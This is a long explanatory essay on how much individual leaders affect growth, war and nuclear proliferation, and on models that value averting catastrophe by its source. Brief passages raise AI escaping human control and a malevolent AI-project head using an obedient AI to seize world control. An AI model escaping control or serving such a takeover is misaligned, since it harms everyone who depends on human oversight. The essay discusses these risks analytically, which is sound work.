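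Jones and Olken studied national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, because the timing of these deaths had nothing to do with the state of the country. There were 77 such deaths between 1945 and 2000, and 57 had usable growth figures for the years before and after. For each of the 57, they compared the country's average growth in the five years before the death with the five years after, and tested whether the change was unusually large.

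On the whole it was. The variance of these changes was 31 percent higher than it would have been if leaders made no difference. The size of the effect follows from

θ² = (J − 1)σ² / (T(1 − ρ)).

Here θ is how much a leader one standard deviation better than average adds to annual growth. J is the observed variance divided by the variance expected if leaders don't matter, σ is the normal variation in growth from year to year, T is the number of years counted both before and after the change of leader, and ρ is the correlation between the quality of one leader and the next. θ is about 1.5 percentage points a year when J is 1.312, σ is 6 percentage points, T is 5 and ρ is zero. If successors resemble their predecessors, the true effect is larger.

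Economic growth rose after some leaders' deaths and fell after others, and the average change was close to zero. China's economy grew by 1.7 percent a year under Mao and 5.9 percent a year afterwards. Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7 percent a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4 percent a year after he died in a plane crash. These are dramatic cases, and growth changed little after many of the 57 deaths.

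The effect came from autocracies. Among 29 autocrats, θ was about 2.1 percentage points, while the deaths of 22 democratic leaders had no detectable effect. The effect was strongest among autocrats who ruled without political parties, and Jones and Olken found none among those whose countries had parties. This fits Weber's view well, though the group without parties contained only nine people.

A leader's sudden death might disrupt an economy even if the successor were equally good, so Berry and Fowler instead used every change of leader from 1876 to 2010. They found that growth matched leaders' real terms in office better than shuffled ones, and they estimate that differences between leaders account for about 24 percent of the variation in growth within countries. The share was similar in countries that were always autocracies and about zero in those that were always democracies.

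According to Berry and Fowler, the economists William Easterly and Steven Pennings found that leaders explain at least as much of the variation in democracies as in autocracies. In *Leader Value Added* (2020), Easterly and Pennings also tried to measure each leader's contribution separately, but could distinguish few of them from chance. History can therefore show that leaders matter without identifying which ones made a difference.

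### When assassins missed

In 1939 Hitler left a Munich beer hall early to catch a train to Berlin because bad weather had stopped him from flying. If he had stayed another 13 minutes, a bomb would probably have killed him. In 1976 a grenade bounced off the chest of Idi Amin, the ruler of Uganda, and killed several bystanders instead. Jones and Olken (2007), in *Hit or Miss?*, used this kind of luck to study institutions and war. They found 298 attempts on national leaders' lives between 1875 and 2004. The attacker used the weapon in 251 of them, and 59 leaders died.

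After an assassination attempt on an autocrat, a country was 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy if the autocrat was killed than if he survived. The difference was still visible ten years later. Later changes of power were also 19 percentage points more likely to follow the country's rules. Killing a democratic leader did not change either likelihood.

These figures compare successful assassination attempts with failed ones, so part of the gap could come from autocrats who survived an attack and then cracked down on their opponents. Jones and Olken think the deaths explain most of the gap, but they base this on a comparison of years with and without attempts, which differ in other ways too.

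The results for war are harder to interpret. In countries already fighting a moderate conflict, the leader's death raised the chance of escalation by 33 percentage points. In countries fighting an intense war, there was weak evidence that it ended the war sooner. The leader's death had no detectable effect on whether a new war began, and the study of natural deaths found no change in conflict either.

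The samples are too small to establish that wars start for reasons that have little to do with the leader, though the result might suggest it. If new wars followed 5 percent of failed assassination attempts and 10 percent of successful ones, a standard statistical test with 59 deaths and 192 failures would miss the difference nearly four times in five.

### Leaders who skip the queue

A change of leader makes little difference if the successor is similar. Leadership scholar Gautam Mukunda built a theory on this idea. According to Big Think's *Measuring Lincoln*, he measures a leader's impact by comparing what happened with what would have happened under the most likely alternative leader. Jack Welch was a celebrated head of General Electric, but the company was so good at choosing managers that the runner-up would probably have done well too.

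In *The paths of glory*, Mukunda (2011) calls the usual process of selecting leaders "filtration". Years of climbing through a party or a company weed out unusual people, so the final candidates are alike. A leader who bypasses this process can be very different from everyone else who might have had the job. If the constraints on that leader are also weak, the result may be much better or much worse than usual.

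He tested this on American presidents. If he is right, unfiltered presidents should cluster at both the top and the bottom of historians' rankings, and they do. In a 2012 interview with Boise State Public Radio, he counted 19 unfiltered presidents out of 40, compared with at most three unfiltered British prime ministers since 1832.

His case studies are more open to dispute. He argues that Jefferson, a filtered president, handled the Louisiana Purchase much as his rivals would have, while Lincoln and Wilson made choices their rivals would not have made. When Neville Chamberlain's views on appeasing Germany differed from those of the other possible prime ministers, British policy followed their views rather than his. Fortune's *Does experience really count for leaders* (2012) questions several of these judgements, including the claim that Jefferson's role was minimal.

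Another weakness of the rankings is that historians may rate a president highly for winning a great war that any president would have had to fight. Mukunda also examined eight famously influential leaders from dictatorships, armies, business and science, and found that all were unfiltered. But choosing leaders who were famous for their influence leaves out the unfiltered leaders who changed nothing.

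If the theory is even roughly right, it matters a great deal for rare disasters. Suppose that filtered and unfiltered leaders are equally reckless on average, but the standard deviation is 1.5 times as large among the unfiltered, and that only leaders at least three of the filtered group's standard deviations above the average would risk a catastrophe. About one in 740 filtered leaders would be that reckless, compared with one in 44 unfiltered leaders. If half of all leaders were unfiltered, they would make up 94 percent of the dangerous ones.

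### Soldiers and rebels

A leader's recklessness is hard to observe before a crisis, but past service in an army or rebel movement is usually on record. In *How Prior Military Experience Influences The Future Militarized Behavior Of Leaders*, Horowitz and Stam (2012) collected the backgrounds of more than 2,500 heads of state who held office between 1875 and 2004, and checked which of them started militarised disputes, a category that covers military challenges to another state well short of war.

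Leaders who had served in the armed forces but never fought were 55 percent more likely to start a dispute in a given year than leaders who had never served. Horowitz and Stam suggest that these leaders are comfortable with military force but have not seen the harm it does. Kaiser Wilhelm II is one of their examples. Former rebels were 58 percent more likely to start a dispute than other leaders, perhaps because only people who accept great risks become rebel leaders.

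For full-scale wars, the finding about service without combat held up, but the effect of a rebel past was too uncertain to distinguish from chance. Countries in dangerous regions might prefer soldiers as leaders, so Horowitz and Stam controlled for recent challenges from other states. Their results also held among leaders whose path to office was closest to random.

*The Experiences That Matter I* (Horowitz, Stam and Ellis, 2015), a chapter of the book *Why Leaders Fight*, uses single experiences to supplement a broader index of each leader's background, because one experience is a crude guide to a whole character. *What Motivates Leaders To Go To War?* (Ellis, Stam and Horowitz, 2016) includes family and occupation as well as military service, and argues that voters can learn something from candidates' lives. Serwer (2016), in *He Who Lets Slip the Dogs of War*, thinks *Why Leaders Fight*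 should have been unnecessary, since everyone knows that Hitler made a difference. But Hitler's case doesn't show how much ordinary leaders differ.

The study closest to nuclear risk is *When Leaders Matter* (Fuhrmann and Horowitz, 2013), which examined 1,322 leaders who held office between 1945 and 2000 and found that former rebels were 542 percent more likely than others to pursue nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Horowitz suggest that because former rebels have fought for control of a state, they know how easily a government can fall, so they value a weapon that deters invasion and distrust allies' promises of protection. Former rebels are also used to taking risks and succeeding. Mao is the clearest example, but the category is broad enough to include Charles de Gaulle.

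*Rebel With A Bomb* (Fuhrmann and Horowitz, 2015) applies its model to Ukraine in 1994, when the country agreed to give up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union. Under Leonid Kuchma, who had never been a rebel, the model gives a 9 percent chance that Ukraine would pursue the bomb. With a former rebel as president and everything else the same, the chance is 38 percent.

Rebels tend to take power in troubled countries, which might want nuclear weapons under any leader. Fuhrmann and Horowitz controlled for civil war, regime type and irregular entry into office, and also made comparisons within the same country. The link between rebel leaders and the pursuit of nuclear weapons held. This is fairly good evidence that the person matters, though a leader can pursue a weapon without being any more likely to use it. *The Study of Leaders in Nuclear Proliferation and How to Reinvigorate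 It* recommends studying leaders' attitudes as well as states' behaviour, which would help to separate the leader's wishes from other people's.

### Narcissists, psychopaths and sadists

Some people worry more about leaders with cruel or self-obsessed personalities than about soldiers and rebels. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) focuses on four overlapping traits. Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate people and disregard morality for one's own ends. Narcissism is inflated self-importance with a constant need for admiration. Psychopathy combines callousness and a lack of guilt with boldness and impulsiveness, and sadism is pleasure in other people's suffering. Most people have a little of at least one of these traits, but the paper uses "malevolent" only for people who have some of them to an extreme degree.

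They argue that such people are unusually likely to reach the top, because they want power more than others do and have fewer scruples about how they get it. Studies have estimated that psychopathy and narcissistic personality disorder each affect 2 percent or more of the general population. Nobody has measured well how much more likely people with dangerous traits are to become leaders, but if, for example, they were 2 percent of the population and five times as likely as others to become leaders, they would make up about 9 percent of leaders.

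The main historical evidence comes from Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torture, and Hitler reportedly watched a film of his would-be assassins' executions repeatedly. Althaus and Baumann expect malevolent leaders to make great-power wars more likely and to act more recklessly in situations like the Cuban Missile Crisis. They cite Gallagher and Allen, who found that American presidents who scored higher on altruism were less likely to use military force.

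Advanced technology could make such a leader's influence permanent. A malevolent head of an AI project might ignore warning signs about a dangerous system. If the system were safe and obedient, they might use it to take control of the world, and technology that prevented ageing would remove the usual limit on a dictator's rule. Permanent rule by such a leader would be an existential catastrophe. Althaus and Baumann say that the evidence for several of their broader claims is fairly weak and that they are only somewhat confident in them.

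The most dangerous people may be more patient than the popular picture of a psychopath suggests. Impulsive people often end up in prison, where psychologists have done much of their research on psychopathy. A patient person who feels no guilt can avoid both prison and diagnosis. Measures of psychopathy that weight impulsiveness heavily could therefore rank a petty criminal above a future dictator.

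### Diagnosing dictators afterwards

Historians who describe Stalin's personality already know what he did, so they look for cruelty and find it. Biographers of successful leaders have less reason to look for it. Although Althaus and Baumann acknowledge this problem, it also affects their counterexamples. They name Mikhail Gorbachev, Lee Kuan Yew and Marcus Aurelius as leaders with great power who seemed kinder and governed better, but these men may seem kinder partly because they governed better.

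A fairer test would give psychologists only evidence from before each leader took power, with the names removed, and ask them to predict who would do great harm. It would have to include many ambitious politicians who turned out to be harmless, because studying only the leaders who did great harm can't show how often people with the same traits do no serious harm.

Judging living leaders from a distance is not much easier. The American Psychiatric Association has told its members since 1973 not to diagnose public figures they have not examined. Slovic and McDermott's 2026 warning about Trump has the same problem. Public behaviour can also hide these traits, since many dictators have presented themselves as selfless servants of the people.

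Sincere belief makes it even harder to diagnose what makes a leader dangerous. Stalin risked prison and death for communism before he had any power, so a cruel leader can also be a sincere believer. Sincere belief can also do great damage without cruelty. Jones and Olken mention that Ayatollah Khomeini described Iran's war with Iraq in strictly religious terms, which reportedly prevented peace talks for years. A negative utilitarian who wanted to end humanity out of compassion could show no sign of sadism on any test.

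Althaus and Baumann reply that malevolent people are more likely to adopt violent ideologies. That may be true, but a screening programme for the four traits would still miss fanatics who don't have them.

### What could screening do?

Most tests for these traits are interviews or questionnaires, and an intelligent person can lie in both. Althaus and Baumann want measures that candidates can't easily manipulate, and suggest asking former colleagues, who have seen how the candidate behaves. They would use such measures for heads of government and chief executives, among others.

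Even a good test would reject many harmless people. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 5 percent of candidates are reckless and each have a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a term, while the rest each have a 0.1 percent chance. A test catches 80 percent of the reckless candidates if they answer honestly, but only 20 percent if they lie well. It also wrongly rejects 10 percent of the other candidates. The table shows the results for 1,000 candidates.

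| Screening | Reckless candidates rejected | Harmless candidates rejected | Reckless share of those who pass | Average risk per term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 50 | 0 of 950 | 5% | 1.10% |
| Honest answers | 40 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 1.2% | 0.33% |
| Reckless candidates lie well | 10 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 4.5% | 0.99% |

If candidates answer honestly, the test removes more than two thirds of the risk, although 70 percent of the people it rejects are harmless. Rejecting them might be acceptable for a post whose holder could end civilisation, since many others could fill it. If reckless candidates lie well, the test rejects just as many harmless people but removes almost none of the risk.

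Real tests might do even worse, because a broad question flags too many people. In one survey of more than 37,000 people, over 16 percent agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant suffering themselves. Hardly any of them will ever torture anyone. Disqualifying everyone who gave such an answer would exclude a large part of the population and encourage others to lie.

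Screening also gives power to whoever runs it, and a government could declare its rivals mentally unfit. It would be safer to publish independent assessments and let voters or directors decide. Requiring a second person's consent after a worrying result, rather than excluding the candidate, would make a false alarm much less harmful. Career records have an advantage over questionnaires because a candidate can't fake twenty years in public office. Mukunda's *Picking Presidents* offers a method for assessing presidential candidates before they win.

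### Does the situation matter more than the person?

Many political scientists would disagree with this focus on individual leaders. Fuhrmann and Horowitz describe the classic realist view, in which states seek nuclear weapons because they face threats, and different individuals would make similar choices in the same position. Another explanation is institutional. *Making It Personal*, a study of regimes and nuclear weapons, argues that dictators who hold power personally are the most likely to want nuclear weapons because they face few internal constraints and see the weapons as protection for their regime. This fits Kemp's view that unchecked power is the common source of catastrophic risks.

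Psychologists have had a similar argument about ordinary people. In Stanley Milgram's best-known experiment, in the early 1960s, 26 of 40 men obeyed instructions to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks, up to the machine's highest setting. Few of them can have been sadists, but the other 14 men refused under the same instructions, so the situation did not fully determine what they did. Milgram's volunteers also resemble the officers who carry out an order more than the president who gives it.

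In 1968 the psychologist Walter Mischel argued that personality tests rarely have a correlation above about 0.3 with what people do in a particular situation. A correlation of 0.3 explains only 9 percent of the variation in behaviour, but traits matter more at the extremes. If a trait and reckless behaviour both follow normal distributions with that correlation, someone with an average level of the trait has about a 0.7 percent chance of being among the most reckless 1 percent. For someone three standard deviations above average, the chance is about 7 percent, or roughly nine times as high.

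The evidence on leaders who had been soldiers suggests that character and institutions work together. Horowitz and Stam found that leaders with combat experience were generally no more likely than other leaders to start disputes, but they were more likely to do so in harsh autocracies and military regimes. Such regimes may promote the most aggressive veterans, and they restrain their leaders less. Consent rules add restraint, and the rule that reportedly gave Arkhipov a say would have given one to any officer in his position.

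Althaus and Baumann accept that political instability and extremist ideology may explain much of what happened under Hitler, Stalin and Mao. They claim only that personality can also make a substantial difference, at least in autocracies. The evidence on growth and institutions supports this claim. It doesn't show that the four traits made the difference, because Jones and Olken didn't measure personality.

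### From growth and wars to the end of civilisation

No leader in these studies faced a decision that was certain to end civilisation, so any conclusion about such decisions is an extrapolation. Economic growth is a particularly distant comparison because it reflects thousands of policies over several years, and leaders can usually correct a bad one.

Democratic leaders have been found to make little difference to growth, perhaps because legislatures, courts and parties prevent them from doing what they want. If so, the finding is weak evidence about a president with sole authority over nuclear weapons, who would be better compared with the autocrats who ruled without parties. Fuhrmann and Horowitz note that nuclear weapons programmes are among the most secretive and discretionary that governments run, even in democracies.

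Berry and Fowler suggest another possibility, that democracies consistently choose leaders of similar quality. Such leaders might also behave similarly in a nuclear crisis, in which case the finding would be reassuring. It would be more reassuring for Britain than for the United States if Mukunda is right that nearly half of the presidents he studied bypassed the usual selection process.

The historical evidence applies best to slow decisions, so it is a better guide to which leaders will cause a nuclear crisis than to which of them will launch during one. A leader starting a dispute or a weapons programme has time to impose a personal view on advisers and officials. A president with ten minutes to judge a warning depends heavily on what the radar shows and which options the military has prepared, although temperament may also matter more when there is no time to think.

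The size of the effect is even less certain. A rebel past raised a leader's chance of starting a dispute by 58 percent and of pursuing nuclear weapons by 542 percent. If it raised the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 58 percent, replacing such a leader with someone otherwise similar would cut that risk by 37 percent. If it raised the risk by 542 percent, the same replacement would cut it by 84 percent. The historical record doesn't show which figure is closer for a nuclear launch.

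There is less historical evidence about the leaders of AI companies. Berry and Fowler found little evidence that chief executives affect their firms' performance, perhaps because companies hire similar people or because markets leave executives little choice. But a firm's profits are very weak evidence of whether its head would release a dangerous model. A founder who controls most of the votes at a leading company has more in common with an autocrat than with the average chief executive, so the evidence on autocrats is probably the better guide for such founders.

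## What is the future worth if one person's decision nearly ended it?

Stopping a leader from ending civilisation saves the future that civilisation would otherwise lose. Trammell (2018), in *Which World Gets Saved*, argues that the value of that future can depend heavily on what the danger was. Preventing a 1 percent chance that a war ends civilisation can therefore be worth much more or less than preventing a 1 percent chance that an asteroid does.

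An effort to prevent nuclear war saves the world only if there would have been a war without it. In that case, the world was probably more prone to war than people had thought, which is a bad sign for the rest of its future. People deciding whether to support the effort can take this into account in advance, even if they will never find out whether it succeeded.

Trammell illustrates this with two hypotheses about human nature. One is that violence will keep declining until humanity is permanently at peace. The other is that some anger and impulsiveness will always remain and keep causing world wars and mass torture.

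### Which worlds need saving?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity has a 70 percent chance of being peaceful and a 30 percent chance of being violent. If its future is worth 100 when peaceful and 10 when violent, the expected value of its future is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 10 = 73. Suppose also that the risk of a final war is 2 percent for a peaceful humanity and 20 percent for a violent one.

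Out of 1,000 such worlds, 700 are peaceful and 14 of those are heading for a final war. The other 300 are violent and 60 of those are heading for one. An effort that prevents the war therefore rescues 74 worlds, of which 81 percent are violent. The average value of the rescued futures is

(14 × 100 + 60 × 10) / 74 ≈ 27.

An asteroid is as likely to hit a peaceful world as a violent one, so a future saved from an asteroid is still worth 73. Removing a 7.4 percent chance of an impact would add 5.4 to the expected value of the future, compared with only 2 for removing the same chance of war.

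The average future rescued from war can even have negative value. If the violent future is worth −100, meaning it contains far more suffering than happiness, the average future is worth 40, but the average future rescued from war is worth about −62. Trammell compares war in such a case to a fuse that turns off the lights before the house burns down. Someone who accepted these numbers might support asteroid defence and oppose the work of the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

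That conclusion holds only if the violent future is much worse than extinction. With the other numbers unchanged, rescue from war does harm only if the violent future is worth less than about −23. One commenter on *Which World Gets Saved* doubts that the long-run future would be so bad, because people seek their own happiness more often than others' suffering, and because there is little reason to think pain is easier to create than pleasure. The calculation also leaves out everyone alive today, billions of whom would die in a final war. Trammell presents the negative case as an extreme, and the milder result, that rescue is worth less than it seems, is much easier to defend.

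Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) gives a similar example without assuming anything about human nature. In it, the world is equally likely to be well run, with a future 19 percent as good as the best feasible one, or badly run, with a future 1 percent as good. The risk of existential catastrophe is 2 percent in the first case and 38 percent in the second. On average, the future is 10 percent as good as the best feasible one, but if the world had to be saved from catastrophe, there is a 95 percent chance that it is badly run, and the average drops to 1.9 percent. MacAskill (2025) argues informally in *Introducing Better Futures* that a world that needs saving is more likely to be uncoordinated, poorly directed or vulnerable.

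Preventing an AI takeover can also be a sign that the future is worth more than average. Nobody knows how much an AI system could achieve with a given amount of computing power if its algorithms were as efficient as possible. If it could achieve a great deal, AI is more likely to escape human control, but a civilisation that kept control could also do more good with the same computers. Forethought thinks the pessimistic argument is stronger overall but calls this debatable.

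### What one leader shows about everyone else

The example assumes that a final war would reveal something about humanity as a whole, which a commenter on Trammell's post questioned in December 2018. One person's decision to start a nuclear war is weak evidence about humanity if people differ greatly from one another. The same is true if the situation drove the decision, since that person might have acted peacefully in another one. Even if most people would have done the same, that shows only how they behave now, and education, culture or eventually biology could change their behavior.

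If people differ, the danger may come from one unusual leader whom a peaceful world is as likely to have as a violent one. Let the risk of a final war be 5 percent in both. Out of 1,000 worlds, 35 peaceful ones and 15 violent ones then need rescuing, and the average value of their futures is

(35 × 100 + 15 × 10) / 50 = 73.

The future is worth the same if one leader's decision nearly ended it as if an asteroid nearly did. The leader may be as cruel as anyone in history, but stopping that leader is no evidence that the rest of humanity is cruel.

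An analyst often won't know whether a leader is unusual. If the two explanations were equally likely, and both implied the same overall chance of war, the rescued future would be worth about 50, halfway between 27 and 73. The historical evidence that leaders differ, at least where institutions don't constrain them, supports a figure nearer the top of that range.

The possibility of change also raises the value of preventing a war. If a violent humanity that survived had an even chance of becoming peaceful, its future would be worth 55 instead of 10. The average future rescued from war would then be worth about 64, still below the overall average, which would rise to 86.5. The commenter compares giving Trammell's argument too much weight to letting a child keep a gun on the grounds that, if something went wrong, it would show the child had always been reckless.

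Trammell accepted this as a good argument against drawing strong conclusions from a near-term nuclear war. He added that human psychology was only an example, and that the value of a rescued future could depend on other things, such as how technology develops. The commenter replied that most of these also depend on human behaviour, which people can change. That reply seems too optimistic, because if a technology makes mass destruction easy, as in Bostrom's story of the easily made bomb, it may spread much faster than people's behaviour can change.

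### Near misses caused by bad luck or bad institutions

In the example, only the ratio between the two risks affects the value of a rescued future. If a catastrophe is k times as likely in the violent world as in the peaceful one, the rescued future is worth

(70 + 3k) / (0.7 + 0.3k).

The table applies this to several kinds of danger. The ratios are illustrations, not estimates.

| What nearly caused the catastrophe | Ratio of risks, violent to peaceful | Value of the rescued future |
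|---|---|---|
| An asteroid | 1 | 73 |
| A random technical fault | 1 | 73 |
| One unusual leader | 1 | 73 |
| Institutions that select dangerous leaders | 3 | 49 |
| A violent human psychology | 10 | 27 |

If the near miss was pure bad luck, the value stays at 73. For example, if a faulty computer chip sends a president a convincing false warning, and such chips are equally common everywhere, the near miss is no evidence of how good the future will be. *Focusing on flourishing even when survival is unlikely*, a post on the LessWrong forum, describes an extreme case in which humanity's survival depends entirely on the random numbers with which one AI training run begins, and there is only a 1 percent chance that they are good ones. The worlds where humanity survives are improbable, but most are otherwise ordinary.

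Another commenter on Trammell's post pointed out that much of the danger from nuclear weapons is accidental, and that accidents don't show that the future will be violent. Trammell agreed that this might leave little difference between the Nuclear Threat Initiative and asteroid defence. But as long as some of the Initiative's work prevents deliberate wars, the worlds it saves will include more violent ones than a random selection would.

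Some accidents are partly due to neglect, though. A government that fails to maintain its warning systems will have more false alarms, and it may manage other dangers just as badly. A near miss caused by such neglect is a bad sign for the future even if everyone involved was peaceful. The loss of the Norwegian notice in 1995 could have been due to either bad luck or neglect.

Institutions that select dangerous leaders come between luck and human nature in the table. They are some evidence about the society that tolerates them, but a peaceful society can also have a badly designed constitution. They are also easier to replace than human nature. A near miss may persuade people to try replacing them, but only if people learn of it. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link in 1963, the year after the Cuban Missile Crisis.

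Preventing a catastrophe can also show which precautions deserve more money. One reader of Trammell's post imagines that a programme against bioterrorism turns out to have prevented human extinction. Its success would mean that somebody had been willing and able to cause the catastrophe. That person, or someone similar, might later try another technology, so money might be better spent on measures that work against any such attacker than on defences against one kind of biological weapon.

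### A danger that passes and a danger that returns

A civilisation that survives one dangerous leader may still fall to the next. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, shows how much this affects the value of a rescue. He extends a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in which every century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. Nothing after extinction has any value. The expected value of the future is then

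v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

The future is worth only 4v, or four centuries of human life, if the risk is 20 percent per century, and 999v if the risk is 0.1 percent.

Suppose someone eliminates this century's 20 percent risk, but the same risk returns in every later century. Surviving this century is worth 5v, which is v for the century itself plus an expected 4v from later centuries. The chance of surviving rises from 80 to 100 percent, so the gain is 0.2 × 5v = 1v. If the risk in later centuries is only 1 percent, surviving this century is worth v + 99v = 100v, and the gain is 0.2 × 100v = 20v.

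The danger this century is the same in both cases, but preventing it is worth 20 times as much when it won't return. In general, the gain is v times the risk removed this century, divided by the risk in each later century.

A single dangerous ruler is a good example of a passing danger. If one ruler accounts for the whole 20 percent and the successors are ordinary people with a risk of 1 percent per century, stopping that ruler is worth 20v. But if the political system produces an equally dangerous ruler every century, stopping this one is worth only 1v, because somebody will have to stop the next one too.

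A 20 percent risk of a fatal technical fault in every century is not evidence of anything bad about human nature, so it gives no reason to expect a worse future than average. But preventing one fault still gains only 1v, because the same risk returns the next century. Preventing a catastrophe is worth more when the danger comes from an unusual ruler, because that danger isn't evidence of a bad future either, and it ends when the ruler leaves.

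Many dangers last for some time and then end. Thorstad's model covers these too by keeping the risk high for N centuries before it falls. The table shows the value of removing this century's 20 percent risk if the risk eventually drops to 1 percent per century.

| Centuries of high risk, including this one | Value of removing this century's risk |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20v |
| 2 | 16.2v |
| 5 | 8.8v |
| 10 | 3.6v |
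| 20 | 1.3v |

*High risk, low reward*, a later version of Thorstad's paper, compares two people who each face a 20 percent chance of dying every day. One faces it only for a weekend and can expect a long life afterwards, so they should do a great deal to survive. The other faces it for a year and will almost certainly die whatever they do on the first day, so they might do better to enjoy the time they have.

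Lasting dangers deserve no less attention, but a temporary remedy is worth little against them. A constitutional reform that permanently cut the risk from 20 to 1 percent per century would raise the value of the future from 4v to 99v, a gain of 95v. The reform would have to last, because Thorstad calculates that eliminating all risk for N centuries gains only N times v if the old danger then returns. Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, extends the model to efforts whose effects persist for different lengths of time, which matters for any law that a later government could repeal.

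The gap between passing and returning dangers is wider if the future improves. Suppose the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. Removing this century's 20 percent risk then gains 5v if the same risk returns every century, and 2,000v if later risk is 1 percent per century.

### Will later centuries be safe?

The figure of 20v holds only if every other danger is also small. Replacing a dangerous president does not reduce the risk from engineered pandemics. If the president adds 10 percentage points to this century's risk, and other causes add 10 percentage points in this and every later century, replacing the president gains only 0.1/0.1 = 1v, even though it permanently removes that danger.

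Thorstad doubts that the overall risk will fall far enough. New technology is the main reason to think the risk is high now, and future technology will presumably be more powerful. He considers three reasons the risk might fall: humanity may become wiser, richer societies may spend much more on safety, and people may settle other planets. He finds none of them strong enough. Space settlement, for example, would help mostly with natural disasters such as asteroid impacts. Ord estimates that natural disasters have only a one in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next century, compared with one in six for all causes. Thorstad leaves open whether advanced AI could make the world much safer.

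Sotos's model adds to the doubt, because if thousands of people could end civilisation, the world would still be dangerous after any one of them was gone.

But the case for stopping a dangerous ruler can hold even without confidence that later centuries will be safe. If the risk has only a 10 percent chance of falling to 1 percent, and otherwise stays at 20 percent, the expected gain is 0.1 × 20v + 0.9 × 1v = 2.9v. More than two thirds of that gain comes from the unlikely safe case. Thorstad's argument therefore supports the claim that the gain is less than astronomical much better than it supports the claim that the gain is small.

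### Leaders who keep coming

The most serious objection to treating a dangerous leader as bad luck is that somebody chose that leader or failed to stop their rise to power. If a political system rewards ruthlessness, the next leader is likely to resemble the last. The near miss is then evidence that the danger will return and that the society governs itself badly.

A footnote to *The Basic Case for Better Futures* connects this point with Thorstad's model. Analysts don't know how high the annual risk is, and most preventable catastrophes are in worlds where it is high. Preventing one is therefore evidence of more danger to come.

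To see how large the effect could be, imagine that political institutions are equally likely to be sound or faulty. Sound ones carry a risk of 1 percent in every century and faulty ones carry 20 percent. Surviving this century is worth 100v with sound institutions and 5v with faulty ones, an average of 52.5v. But out of 1,000 worlds, only five with sound institutions need rescuing this century, compared with 100 with faulty ones. The average value of survival in the rescued worlds is

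(5 × 100v + 100 × 5v) / 105 ≈ 9.5v.

So if the leader is a product of the institutions, the future is worth less than a fifth of what it seemed worth before the near miss. If the leader would have been equally likely to gain power under either kind of institution, the future is still worth 52.5v.

The chance of reform makes up some of the difference. If a near miss gave faulty institutions a 10 percent chance of becoming permanently sound, the rescued future would be worth about 18.6v, roughly twice its value without that chance. The possibility of reform is a strong practical reason to publicise near misses.

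An analyst can look for evidence about which explanation is right. A dangerous leader who came to power through an assassination or a freak election result, after a long line of cautious leaders, is probably an exception. Several dangerous leaders in a row, all chosen by the same party in the same way, are much better evidence of a faulty system.

### Is one's own effort evidence?

Trammell treats a coming war as bad news about humanity. A commenter asked why the effort to prevent it shouldn't count as good news. If people today choose to restrain malicious leaders, perhaps people in the future will too.

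The answer depends partly on decision theory. Under causal decision theory, people should judge an act only by what it would cause. Evidential decision theory instead recommends the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out, even if the act doesn't cause all of the good outcomes.

Causal and evidential decision theory can disagree in the example where the violent future is worth −100. Preventing war causes the expected value of the future to fall by 4.6, because most of the worlds it saves are violent, so a person following causal decision theory should not prevent it. But suppose that a person has an 80 percent chance of choosing to prevent war if humanity is peaceful, and only a 20 percent chance if it is violent. Choosing to prevent war would then be evidence that humanity is peaceful. The expected value of the future is about 81 given that choice and about −14 given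 the opposite one, so a person following evidential decision theory should prevent the war.

Trammell acknowledged this disagreement but did not take a side. It probably matters less in practice than one would expect from these numbers, because one person's decision to support a peace campaign is very weak evidence about eight billion others. One leader's decision to start a war is weak evidence for the same reason. Facts that people already know, such as how many organisations work to prevent nuclear war, should affect the starting estimate under either theory and should not count again when somebody decides to join one.

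Lukas Gloor, commenting on the post in 2022, wondered whether there was something "a bit fishy" about imagining only the worlds where one's own contribution is decisive. This is legitimate in principle. In the other worlds the effort changes nothing, so their futures can't be part of its benefit. The scientist who considers publishing a dangerous result reasons the same way, since publication matters only if every colleague stays silent.

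### Can anybody use these values?

Gloor, who often used Trammell's reasoning to compare projects, was also not sure that it had ever given him a useful conclusion. Estimating the chance of a nuclear war is already hard. To value a rescue, an analyst also has to estimate how much more likely the war would be in a bad world than in a good one, and how much worse the bad world's future would be.

*Focusing on flourishing even when survival is unlikely* argues that such estimates are hardest when catastrophe is likely. If most worlds are heading for disaster, the worlds that survive are mostly strange. For example, civilisation may have collapsed, or terrorists may have halted AI development by attacking data centres. These worlds differ so much that a policy that helps in one may do harm in another.

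Another reader of Trammell's post guessed that careful analysis would shift attention from nuclear war towards AI, but doubted that it deserved more than a few days' work. The analysis would soon run into questions that nobody has good evidence on, such as whether a society that had nearly died out in a biological attack would be better or worse placed to build a good future.

Rough values may be enough for some decisions. In the main example, the adjustment makes a rescue from an asteroid worth 2.7 times as much as a rescue from war. If Ord is right, the chance of existential catastrophe from all causes is more than 1,000 times the chance from natural causes. Neither this adjustment nor the fivefold one in Forethought's example could make asteroids the more important danger. Only a future worse than extinction could reverse the order, and the case for expecting one is weak.

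The argument is more useful for choosing between ways to reduce the same danger. Requiring a second person's consent may stop a violent leader without making anyone less violent, so the worlds it saves will often remain dangerous. Trammell contrasts this kind of effort with work that persuades people to care about a wider range of beings. Such work might prevent wars, but only by first making people kinder, so the worlds it saves would tend to be good. But it would be far too slow to stop a leader already in office.
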